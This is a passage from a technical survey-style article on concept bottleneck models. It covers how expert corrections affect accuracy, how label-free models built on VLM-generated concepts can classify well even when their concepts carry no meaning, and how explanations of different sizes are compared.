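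The benchmark has five concept sets. The "right" set contains every body part in the rule except elbows, seven in total. The "discovered" set lists six foot subtypes instead of foot shape, so it misses four others that appear only in the test. The third set uses the discovered concepts with labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A language model wrote the fourth set, and the fifth consists of single words ranked by CLIP.

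With perfect corrections, the average accuracy over ten runs was:

| Concepts | Design | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Right | CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Right | ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Right | ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| Discovered | CBM | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
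| Discovered | CEM | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| Discovered | ProbCBM | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Discovered | ECBM | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

The black box is 88% accurate. With the right concepts, every design exceeds that once all concepts are correct, but only the CBM clearly does so after a single correction. With the discovered concepts, no design exceeds the black box, though the CEM comes closest, roughly matching it.

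Unlike the CBM, the other three designs also pass on information from the image, so they could have made up for the missing foot shape. Skirzyński and colleagues found that each failed for a different reason.

The **CEM**'s vectors contain the missing foot shape, but in a form that its label predictor cannot reliably use. A probe trained on robots with the unlisted feet told pointy from flat with at least 99% accuracy. Across four training runs, probes trained on the listed feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unlisted ones. In the run with 90%, the CEM classified 83% of robots with unlisted feet correctly, against 71% to 74% in the other three. The label predictor had learned only from listed feet, so it could use the information about unlisted feet only when the CEM happened to encode it similarly.

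**ProbCBM** learns its vectors for "present" and "absent" by matching them to its concept predictor. That predictor cannot recognise knees, so the two vectors for knees end up nearly identical. Correcting "knees" therefore replaces a vector computed from the image with one that carries almost no information.

The **ECBM** uses the same image features to detect concepts and to predict the label. When the researchers retrained it without the concept objectives, its accuracy before any correction rose by 8 points, so learning the discovered concepts had made the features less useful for predicting the label. With the right concepts, the ECBM reached 87.3%, so learning concepts is not always harmful. Accuracy dips after the first correction because the model switches from predicting from the image to predicting from concepts that are still mostly uncorrected.

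Under a second rule, only robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees are Drents, so 87.5% of robots are Glorps. One perfect correction from the right concept set raised the CBM from 83.9% to 95.2% and the CEM from 86.4% to 93.2%. The ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp and stayed at 87.5%. The CEM does better than the ProbCBM because its RandInt training lets the label error shape its vectors, so the vectors differ even for concepts it cannot detect. This matters in medicine, where a model can be accurate by always predicting the common diagnosis, and a correction has to lead the model to the rare one.

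### When corrections make a model worse

All the models trained on the three automatic concept sets lost accuracy after corrections, except for the CEM on the CLIP-labelled set, which barely changed. The CBM fell from 71.9% to 53.6% on the CLIP-labelled concepts and from 72.7% to 64.1% on those written by a language model. (For these sets, the CBM was a label-free CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP's scores instead of human labels.)

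To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to present or absent. This changes no answer, so any loss of accuracy comes from replacing the model's original scores or vectors. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, on the robots that received corrections:

| Concepts | Design | Own answers | True values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
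| Right | CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| Right | CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| Right | ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| Right | ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
| CLIP-labelled | CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| CLIP-labelled | CEM | −3.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| CLIP-labelled | ProbCBM | −13.8 | −9.7 | 4.1 |
| CLIP-labelled | ECBM | −44.5 | −43.2 | 1.3 |

The last column estimates how much the true value helps once it has replaced the model's score. With the right concepts, it helps a lot in every design, but in all except the CBM the replacement itself first lowers accuracy. With CLIP-labelled concepts, the true value barely helps, and the replacement still lowers accuracy. The models' predictions had depended on leaked information in the scores, which any correction erases. The CEM's overall accuracy hardly changed because only about 5% of robots met the threshold for a correction.

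Two real datasets show a similar pattern. On Derm7pt, correcting every concept raised a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections, then rose to 68.8% after all seven.

On 25 CUB species with the original image-level labels, full correction raised the accuracy of the CBM with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered that of the label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. These results come from a single training run, but the gap is very large. The uncorrected label-free model was the most accurate of the four, so someone who doesn't plan to correct concepts would have reason to choose it.

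### An imperfect corrector

Tests with a perfect corrector overstate how well the CBM would perform in practice. Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With the right concepts, one correction by this expert raised the CBM's accuracy to 88.6%, about level with the black box. Allowing three corrections lowered it to 86.6%, and correcting every concept lowered it to 86.0%. The model already detects most concepts well, so further checks by a fallible expert introduce more errors than they fix. The best number of corrections therefore depends on who makes them and can't be found by testing with a perfect corrector.

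They then had a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answer the same questions from a larger, 224-pixel image. It was also right about 80% of the time, but across the right and discovered concepts it recovered only 11% of the improvement from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert.

The difference came from the knees, where the language model's answers were no better than chance. It did better on the other parts, while the expert was equally reliable on all parts. When the two swapped only their answers about knees, the language model's score with one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, and the expert's fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. A newer language model might well recognise the knees, but average concept accuracy still wouldn't show whether a corrector is reliable where the concept predictor is weak.

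Practitioners sometimes fix the sign of a label predictor's weight to match expert knowledge, but this can make corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or positive. Since its true value is negative, training set it to zero, which is why their CBM ignored the knees. The constraint removed most of the benefit of corrections but barely changed accuracy on the training data (91.5% with it and 93.0% without), so an ordinary check would have missed the problem. Anyone adding such a constraint should test accuracy both before and after corrections.

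### Checking Sudoku boards

In the automation benchmark, models classify images of completed 9 × 9 Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. Each of the 27 concepts indicates whether one row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9, and a board is valid only if all 27 are present. The images mix printed and handwritten digits. The dataset has 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

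With a target of 99% selective accuracy, the average work saved over ten runs was:

| Resolution | Design | No checks | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels per cell | CBM | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| 50 pixels per cell | CEM | 72.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| 50 pixels per cell | ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| 50 pixels per cell | ECBM | 53.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 58.0% |
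| 10 pixels per cell | CBM | 58.8% | 63.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 10 pixels per cell | CEM | 36.4% | 38.3% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| 10 pixels per cell | ProbCBM | 39.6% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| 10 pixels per cell | ECBM | 34.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

The black-box model saved only 2.6% of the work at the higher resolution and 4.3% at the lower one. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that its confidence is rarely high enough because it must learn the whole validity rule at once, while a concept-based model learns 27 simpler rules and how to combine them.

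This is plausible, but the concept-based models had two other advantages. They trained on 27 concept labels per board, or 16,200 in total, while the black box had 600 validity labels. The CBM's network also grouped the cells into rows, columns and blocks in advance, and the other concept-based models used the same backbone, while the black box had to learn these groups. Testing a black box with the same grouping would show how much of the advantage comes from the concepts.

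Differences between the four designs are less certain. The standard errors are often around 10 points, partly because some runs failed. In one CEM run and two ECBM runs at 50 pixels, no threshold met the 99% target on the validation boards, so the researchers counted the coverage as zero. Without its failed run, the CEM would average about 99% coverage after full checking, instead of the reported 89.5%. With a 90% target, every design decided at least 98% of the boards at 50 pixels without help.

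Checking more concepts does not always save more work. At 50 pixels, between 38% and 49% of the boards that the CBM, ProbCBM and ECBM deferred remained deferred even with all 27 concepts correct, compared with 12% for the CEM. The CBM's label predictor gave boards with two broken rules an average probability of 0.89 of being valid. It adds up evidence from all 27 concepts, so 25 satisfied rules can outweigh two broken ones.

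The work-saved measure understates the work saved on these boards. It counts each one as fully checked but undecided, although a person who has checked all 27 rules knows the answer. Counting such boards as decided would raise the CBM's work saved after full checking from 74.5% to about 86%. A designer who knows the rule can build it into the label predictor. When Skirzyński and colleagues did this, randomly flipping 30% of the training labels did not change the CBM's accuracy. The same noise lowered the accuracy of a CBM with a learned label predictor by about 5 points and that of the black box by about 20.

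At the lower resolution, concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, because errors add up over 27 concepts. All designs saved less work as a result. The CBM's best budget was three checks per deferred board at 50 pixels and eight at 10 pixels. Choosing the budget on validation boards did only about half a point worse than the best choice on the test boards.

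### From synthetic tasks to real ones

Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks to diagnose models, not rank them. They expect a finding to carry over to a real task that shares the mechanism behind it. For example, checking whether a tax form is complete resembles Sudoku because one missing section makes the whole form invalid. They warn that the absolute figures may be too optimistic for real data.

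The size of the gains on the robot data depends heavily on a deliberate choice to make knees affect the label and to let the simulated corrector, but not the concept predictor, detect them. A hospital might see similar gains if its doctors had sharper images than the model or had examined the patient in person. If doctors and the model struggle with the same findings, corrections will help much less.

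A synthetic benchmark also cannot show whether people will make the corrections that a program makes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 dermatology specialists and trainees, who each diagnosed ten skin photographs with help from a CBM. Only seven of them edited any concepts, and they were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other five. In a second study, 104 people played Blackjack, and 52 of them could edit the concepts of a CBM that suggested moves. Only 23 of the 52 did, again with no significant improvement in accuracy.

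The edits mostly made the skin model's concepts more accurate, but only 14 of 93 changed its predicted label. The researchers classified about half of the skin model edits and two-thirds of the Blackjack edits as attempts to explore how the model would react, not corrections of mistakes. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Edits did maintain or raise the accuracy of a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made worse at reading cards. That model had more concept errors to fix, so this result agrees with the robot results.

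## What changes when concepts are generated instead of annotated?

Generating concepts automatically removes most of the annotation work, but also the assurance that a concept's score measures the property it is named after. The label-free CBMs that lost accuracy under correction belong to a family of designs in which a language model usually proposes the concepts and a vision-language model (VLM) scores or labels them on images, so no one has to annotate concepts by hand.

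### From a class name to a prediction

The label-free CBM is typical of the family. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, build it in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3, lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters remove long names, near-duplicates, names too similar to a class (since "sparrow" would not explain why a bird is a sparrow) and names that match no training image well.
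3. CLIP scores each remaining name on each training image. It turns the image and the text into vectors and measures the cosine similarity between them. A linear layer on top of the backbone learns to reproduce these scores, and concepts that it reproduces poorly drop out.
4. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores. Training penalises non-zero weights, which leaves 25 to 35 per class.

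On CUB this produced 211 concepts and an accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 76.0% for a sparse classifier on the same backbone without concepts. Debole and colleagues list bird concepts that the filters failed to remove, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10".

The main designs differ in where the names come from and how each name gets its score:

| Design | Source of the names | Source of the concept score |
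|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | people, or a public knowledge graph | a direction in the backbone's features, fitted to example images or taken from CLIP's text vector |
| LaBo | a language model, class by class | CLIP's similarity score, used directly |
| Label-free CBM | a language model, pooled over classes | a layer trained to reproduce CLIP's scores |
| VLG-CBM | a language model, class by class | a layer trained on yes-or-no labels from an object detector |
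| DN-CBM | a dictionary, after training | a direction that an algorithm found in CLIP's features |

The post-hoc CBM can add a side-channel to recover lost accuracy. LaBo, from *Language in a Bottle* (2022), selects a subset of the proposed concepts and uses the language model's class assignments to set the starting weights. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) counts a concept as present if the detector Grounding DINO draws a box around it with a high enough confidence score. This removes concepts that the detector never finds, including many non-visual ones.

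DN-CBM reverses the order by learning concepts before naming them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds CLIP's features from a small number of active units, and then name each unit after the closest of 20,000 common English words. The names do not affect the predictions, so accuracy cannot show whether they are right. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows one DN-CBM bird prediction that rests partly on concepts named "Debian" and "Turkmenistan". *CFM* (2026) tests such names separately from accuracy. It uses an automated judge to check whether each named concept is in the image, and compares the results with those for names drawn at random from the same set.

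Zhao and colleagues also ran four of these designs on 11 datasets with the same CLIP backbone:

| Model | Average number of concepts | Accuracy on CUB | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier without concepts | – | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 718 | 58.6% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 68.0% | 75.8% |
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 66.6% | 76.3% |

Three of the four designs score almost as high as a classifier without concepts, but this is less impressive than it seems because the scores don't measure what their names suggest. (The averages here are calculated from the individual results and differ by up to 2.3 points from those Zhao and colleagues report.)

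### The same vocabulary for every model

Generated concepts normally have no true values to compare with. In April 2025, Debole and colleagues made the comparison possible by giving every model they tested the concept vocabulary of an annotated dataset. They left out DN-CBM because it cannot accept a fixed vocabulary. The models had to find a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (Shapes3d, 42 concepts), predict a celebrity's recorded gender (CelebA, 39 concepts) and identify bird species (CUB, 112 concepts).

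They first compared the VLMs' labels with the datasets' own. Precision and recall were:

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models do worst on the simplest images, which are computer-generated. Debole and colleagues suggest that these scenes differ too much from the photographs the VLMs learned from.

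The high figures on CUB are suspicious. The species-wide labels often disagree with what crowdworkers saw in the photographs, so a detector should struggle to match them this closely from the image alone. LLaVA's prompt named the class before asking about the concept, so the model could answer from general knowledge about the species. Grounding DINO may also have benefited from the class label, because the standard VLG-CBM procedure queries it only for concepts listed for the image's class, and the experiment may have kept that step.

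Debole and colleagues then trained a CBM on the datasets' labels, another on LLaVA's labels, and the three VLM-based designs. The averages over five runs were:

| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement (DCI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM, annotated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
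| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | CBM, annotated | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | CBM, annotated | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
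| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The label-free CBM is the clearest example of a model that predicts labels well from poorly predicted concepts. Its label score is within 0.03 of the annotated CBM's on Shapes3d and within 0.01 on CUB, but its concept scores are far worse. On CelebA, every VLM-based model matches or beats the annotated CBM on labels but scores lower on concepts.

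The AUC values below 0.5 would make sense if they are areas under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of images that show the concept instead of 0.5. Each Shapes3d scene has exactly 5 of the 42 concepts, so guessing would average 0.12, and all five models score above that. If so, the concepts are poor but not worse than random. The ranking within each dataset is informative either way.

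The leakage scores also need careful interpretation. On CUB they are near zero for every VLM-based model, but the true concepts there identify every species, so poor concept scores will rarely predict species better and LEAK will be low anyway. VLG-CBM's 0.06 on Shapes3d also means little, because its label predictions there are close to guessing. The high scores on CelebA are better evidence. A value of 0.99 means that a linear classifier could predict gender even from the scores of concepts almost unrelated to it.

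Some differences between the designs come from the backbones. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the CBMs with annotated and LLaVA labels used a ResNet-18, while the others used CLIP. On CUB, all the models except LaBo had a backbone already trained on birds, which Debole and colleagues believe explains LaBo's label score of 0.27. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, where every model used CLIP and LaBo had thousands of concepts, LaBo beat the label-free CBM on CUB by 8 points.

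The VLMs in this study were also small or old by current standards, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to label better. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, March 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on CUB's original image-level attributes. GPT-4.1 agreed with the crowdworkers on 65.9% of labels, and on 69.5% when it first saw example images. The crowdworkers' own mistakes limit how high agreement can go, so these percentages are a weak measure of how well GPT-4.1 labels.

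### Why two linear layers can ignore the names

A simple piece of algebra helps to explain how a label-free CBM can classify well with poor concepts. Let z be the d features that the backbone extracts from an image. The concept layer multiplies them by a matrix W_c, with one row per concept, and the label predictor multiplies the result by W_f:

label scores = W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z.

The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the backbone's features. Adding constants or standardising the concept scores doesn't change this.

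Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best score for some sparrow is 3z₁ + z₂. If the concept layer computes "striped" = z₁ + z₂ and "yellow" = z₁ − z₂, the label predictor gets the right score from 2 × striped + 1 × yellow. Now replace the concepts with two terms from Roman law, so that the layer learns "emperors" = 2z₁ and "magistrate" = z₁ + z₂. The label predictor gets exactly the same score from 1 × emperors + 1 × magistrate, because its weights have changed to compensate for the new concepts.

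This works for any linear classifier if the concept layer has at least as many independent rows as there are features. W_c then has a left inverse W_c⁺, with W_c⁺ W_c equal to the identity matrix, and choosing W_f = W W_c⁺ produces any desired W. With fewer concepts, some information is lost. Srivastava and colleagues proved a bound for a concept layer of k random, untrained rows. If the target classifier has weights w, and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction, the expected squared error is at most

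λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

Half as many random concepts as features therefore halves the bound, and an equal number brings it to zero.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* using ImageNet100, which has 100 object classes. They trained linear CBMs using either 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "yeoxs", or words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law as concepts. Accuracy stayed above 85% in both cases, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier trained on the ResNet-50 features without concepts. The random strings outnumbered the backbone's 2,048 features.

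### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts, defined as the average number of non-zero weights per class. With only five effective concepts, a label predictor is less able to reconstruct the features. In that setting, a random concept layer reached 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.3% for the label-free CBM and 73.2% for VLG-CBM.

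The random layer is a much weaker control on CUB, where it reached 68.9% with five concepts per class, well above the label-free CBM's 53.5% and only 7 points below VLG-CBM. The backbone had already learned to separate these species, which probably made even random mixtures of its features useful.

VLG-CBM's lead over the random layer comes from its labelling step, not from the meaning of its concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with phrases like "bird pizza", it still came close to black-box accuracy with an average of only 1.5 concepts per prediction. VLG-CBM can label a concept as present only in images of the classes to which the language model assigned it. If "bird pizza" is assigned to a single species, learning to detect it is nearly the same as learning to detect that species. The design by Zhao and colleagues, which had the highest accuracy in their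 own comparison, restricts labels in the same way, so it also needs to be tested with meaningless concepts.

When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, with real concepts slightly ahead when few contributed to each prediction. In their own design, a sparse autoencoder finds concepts in the backbone, as DN-CBM does in CLIP. GPT-4.1 then names each concept and labels up to 1,000 images for it, spread across classes, and a new concept layer is trained on those labels. The name therefore affects the score, unlike in DN-CBM. With about five contributing concepts, this model identified 73.7% of birds and clearly beat its random-word version, but the two were about equal with ten or more.

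### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues instead change the concept layer. Their framework, CBM-Suite, puts a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers:

ĉ = W₂ max(0, W₁ z).

The layer learns to reproduce a VLM's standardised similarity scores, and a linear predictor maps its output to labels. The two parts no longer reduce to a single matrix. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, whereas the linear version's accuracy barely changed.

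The ReLU also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. To recover some of this, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is a linear classifier on the backbone's features, without concepts. In the usual notation, the label predictor minimises

α (label error + sparsity penalty) + β T² D(p ‖ q),

where p and q are the teacher's and the CBM's class probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and α and β are weights. The temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities so that the less likely classes count for more. If the teacher gives a photograph 70% for one sparrow and 25% for another, the CBM learns that the two look alike, which the label alone would not show.

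Distillation raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, a set of scene photographs. The classifiers without concepts scored 91.3% and 47.3%. Distillation trains only the label predictor, so it cannot add information to the concept scores. But it trains the predictor to imitate a model that has no concepts, including by using any leaked information already in the scores.

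### Scoring a concept set before training

CBM-Suite also includes a measure meant to reject an unsuitable concept set before anyone trains a model on it. It assumes that a good set explains each image with a few strongly matching concepts. For each image, Tapli and colleagues take the standardised VLM scores of the 100 best-matching concepts and turn them into shares that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(c_j) / Σ_l exp(c_l).

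They then compute the entropy H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j for each image and average it over images. Lower values are better. A second version averages the scores over each class before computing the entropy.

With three concepts and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the entropy is 0.67. If all three scores are equal, the shares are one third each and the entropy is at its maximum, ln 3 = 1.10. For 100 concepts the maximum is ln 100 = 4.61.

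With a VLM called SAIL, the averages were:

| Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

Tapli and colleagues report that the measure separates relevant from irrelevant concept sets across VLMs, but their results are less consistent. Roman law concepts scored better than the relevant ones in 4 of the 12 combinations of four VLMs and three datasets. With CLIP on CUB, for example, they scored 4.42 against 4.46 for the bird attributes. Only SAIL produced large gaps, on two of the three datasets. The measure also doesn't test whether a strongly matching concept is actually in the image.

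### Backbones and VLMs

Tapli and colleagues then combined four backbones with four VLMs. Accuracy on ImageNet100 was:

| Backbone | No concepts | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 96.1% |

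Changing the backbone moves accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and changing the VLM moves it by 3 to 5. SAIL separated relevant from irrelevant concepts best on the entropy measure, but it has the lowest accuracy with every backbone, so the measure can't be used to choose the VLM that will give the most accurate model.

The backbone effect is also large enough to undermine comparisons between papers. CBM-Suite scored 92.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, while the published score for the label-free CBM is 65.1%. But CBM-Suite used the Perception Encoder and the label-free CBM used an older CLIP model, so the 27-point gap shows little about the two designs.

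### Sensitivity to the concept set is not reliance on concepts

Tapli and colleagues argue that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The 25-point drop supports the weaker claim that the choice of concept set affects accuracy. With random strings as concepts, the model must still have labelled roughly 60% of the images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Random strings have no meaning, so the meaning of the concepts can't explain any of those correct answers.

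The algebra suggests where they came from. A VLM's score for a name is the dot product of a text vector and an image vector, so it is a linear function of the image vector. If the concept layer reproduced these scores perfectly, the label predictor would again be a linear classifier, this time on the VLM's image vector instead of the backbone's features. Given enough different names, it could again undo any change of names. The ReLU therefore moves the problem from the backbone's features to the VLM's image vector. Random strings may do worse only because their scores are harder for the concept layer to reproduce. A wide enough ReLU layer can also copy a purely linear one, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), so the architecture alone doesn't rule out the original problem.

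Replacing the concept set cannot show whether each concept's name matches what its score tracks. If someone shuffled the names of all 4,751 relevant ImageNet100 concepts after training, every explanation would be wrong, but accuracy would not change. A model whose "striped" score really tracks yellow would also pass the random-string test.

Testing whether a model relies on its named concepts requires changing those concepts in the trained model and checking whether its predictions change as the names imply. The label-free CBM failed such a test when Skirzyński and colleagues corrected its bird concepts. Tapli and colleagues report no such test for CBM-Suite, and they acknowledge that their distilled models still need checking for leakage. They also ran the random-string comparison only with SAIL and ResNet backbones, so it is unclear whether the 25-point drop would appear with CLIP or SigLIP,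 the VLMs that gave the most accurate models.

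## How can explanations themselves be compared?

Concept accuracy can rank two models only if both predict the same list of concepts, but one may explain a bird by its "striped chest" and another by its "short stout bill". Scoring each model on its own list doesn't make the scores comparable. De Santis and colleagues did this on CUB with machine-made labels and found an average AUC of 90% for their own model and 62% for a version of VLG-CBM. Their model may detect concepts better, but its concepts may also be easier to detect, and GPT-4.1, which labelled them, may be a better annotator than the object detector behind VLG-CBM's labels.

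Even for a single network, the explanation depends on the available concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled images. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with the other.

Researchers have therefore looked for properties they can compare across models that use different concepts, such as the length of an explanation and how useful people find it.

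### Comparing accuracy at equal size

To stop models from gaining accuracy simply by using more concepts, Srivastava and colleagues fix the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1[W_ij ≠ 0].

Here C is the number of classes, W_ij is the weight of concept j for class i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. To bring a model to a target NEC, they train its label predictor with a range of sparsity penalties, take the version closest to the target and remove its smallest weights until it reaches the target. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a user to inspect, and the average accuracy over six NEC values from 5 to 30.

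Explanations commonly show only a model's top five concepts, which hides the rest of the calculation. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only the five largest weights for each class on CUB. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but 0.12% of those from VLG-CBM, which they had trained to an NEC of 5.

A drawback of NEC is that it limits the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues point out that one class can need many concepts even if each image needs only a few. For example, a pineapple may be peeled or growing in a field. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), measures how many concepts each decision uses. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. NCC is the smallest number of concepts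 whose contributions make up a chosen share of the total, such as 95%, averaged over images and classes.

If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a decision, the first three make up 95% of the total, so the explanation's size is three. Counting non-zero weights would give five. Rao and colleagues use a third definition of size, the number of concepts needed to reach 90% of the original class score, so sizes from different papers may not be comparable.

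De Santis and colleagues compared several designs at equal NCC:

| Model | CUB, NCC of 5 | CUB, average of six sizes | ImageNet, NCC of 5 | ImageNet, average of six sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| De Santis and colleagues' model | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Black-box baseline | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

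The label-free CBM gains 13 points on CUB when the score also includes longer explanations, while the model of De Santis and colleagues gains half a point. On ImageNet, the label-free CBM scores higher than DN-CBM when explanations use five concepts but slightly lower on average, so the ranking of two models can depend on the explanation size chosen.

Using the same small number of concepts in each explanation makes the models' accuracies more comparable, but it doesn't show that those concepts are meaningful. VLG-CBM, for example, succeeded even with phrases like "bird pizza".

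### How many concepts people can handle

The main evidence on how long an explanation can be and still be useful comes from the 2022 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they saw, and the interface used the ticks to calculate scores for four possible classes. A separate group saw example images that the model had assigned to each class instead of concepts.

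| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in the image that people ticked. With longer lists, people spent more time on each image but less on each concept, and they missed more.

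The last column shows how often the concepts people ticked gave the highest score to the class the model had predicted. Perfect ticking would have given 100%, because the researchers used only images for which the true concepts led to the model's class. People's mistakes in ticking concepts therefore lowered this figure by about 35 points. The concept groups did only slightly better than the group with example images, and results varied widely between participants.

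When asked to weigh an explanation's simplicity against how often it matches the model, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based on stated preferences, and recognition had already dropped by 11 points at 16 concepts. Both 16 and 32 are far below the 112 attributes of the usual CUB task. The participants had little background in machine learning, and developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer lists.

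### Asking people which explanation is better

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes using human preferences to measure the quality of explanations, which their length can't show. Models don't need to share concepts to be compared this way. The researchers compared the label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite on 100 images from each of CUB, ImageNet-100 and Places365. Each image in a set came from a different class, and they chose the images so that each model's accuracy on the set was within two points of its accuracy on the full test set.

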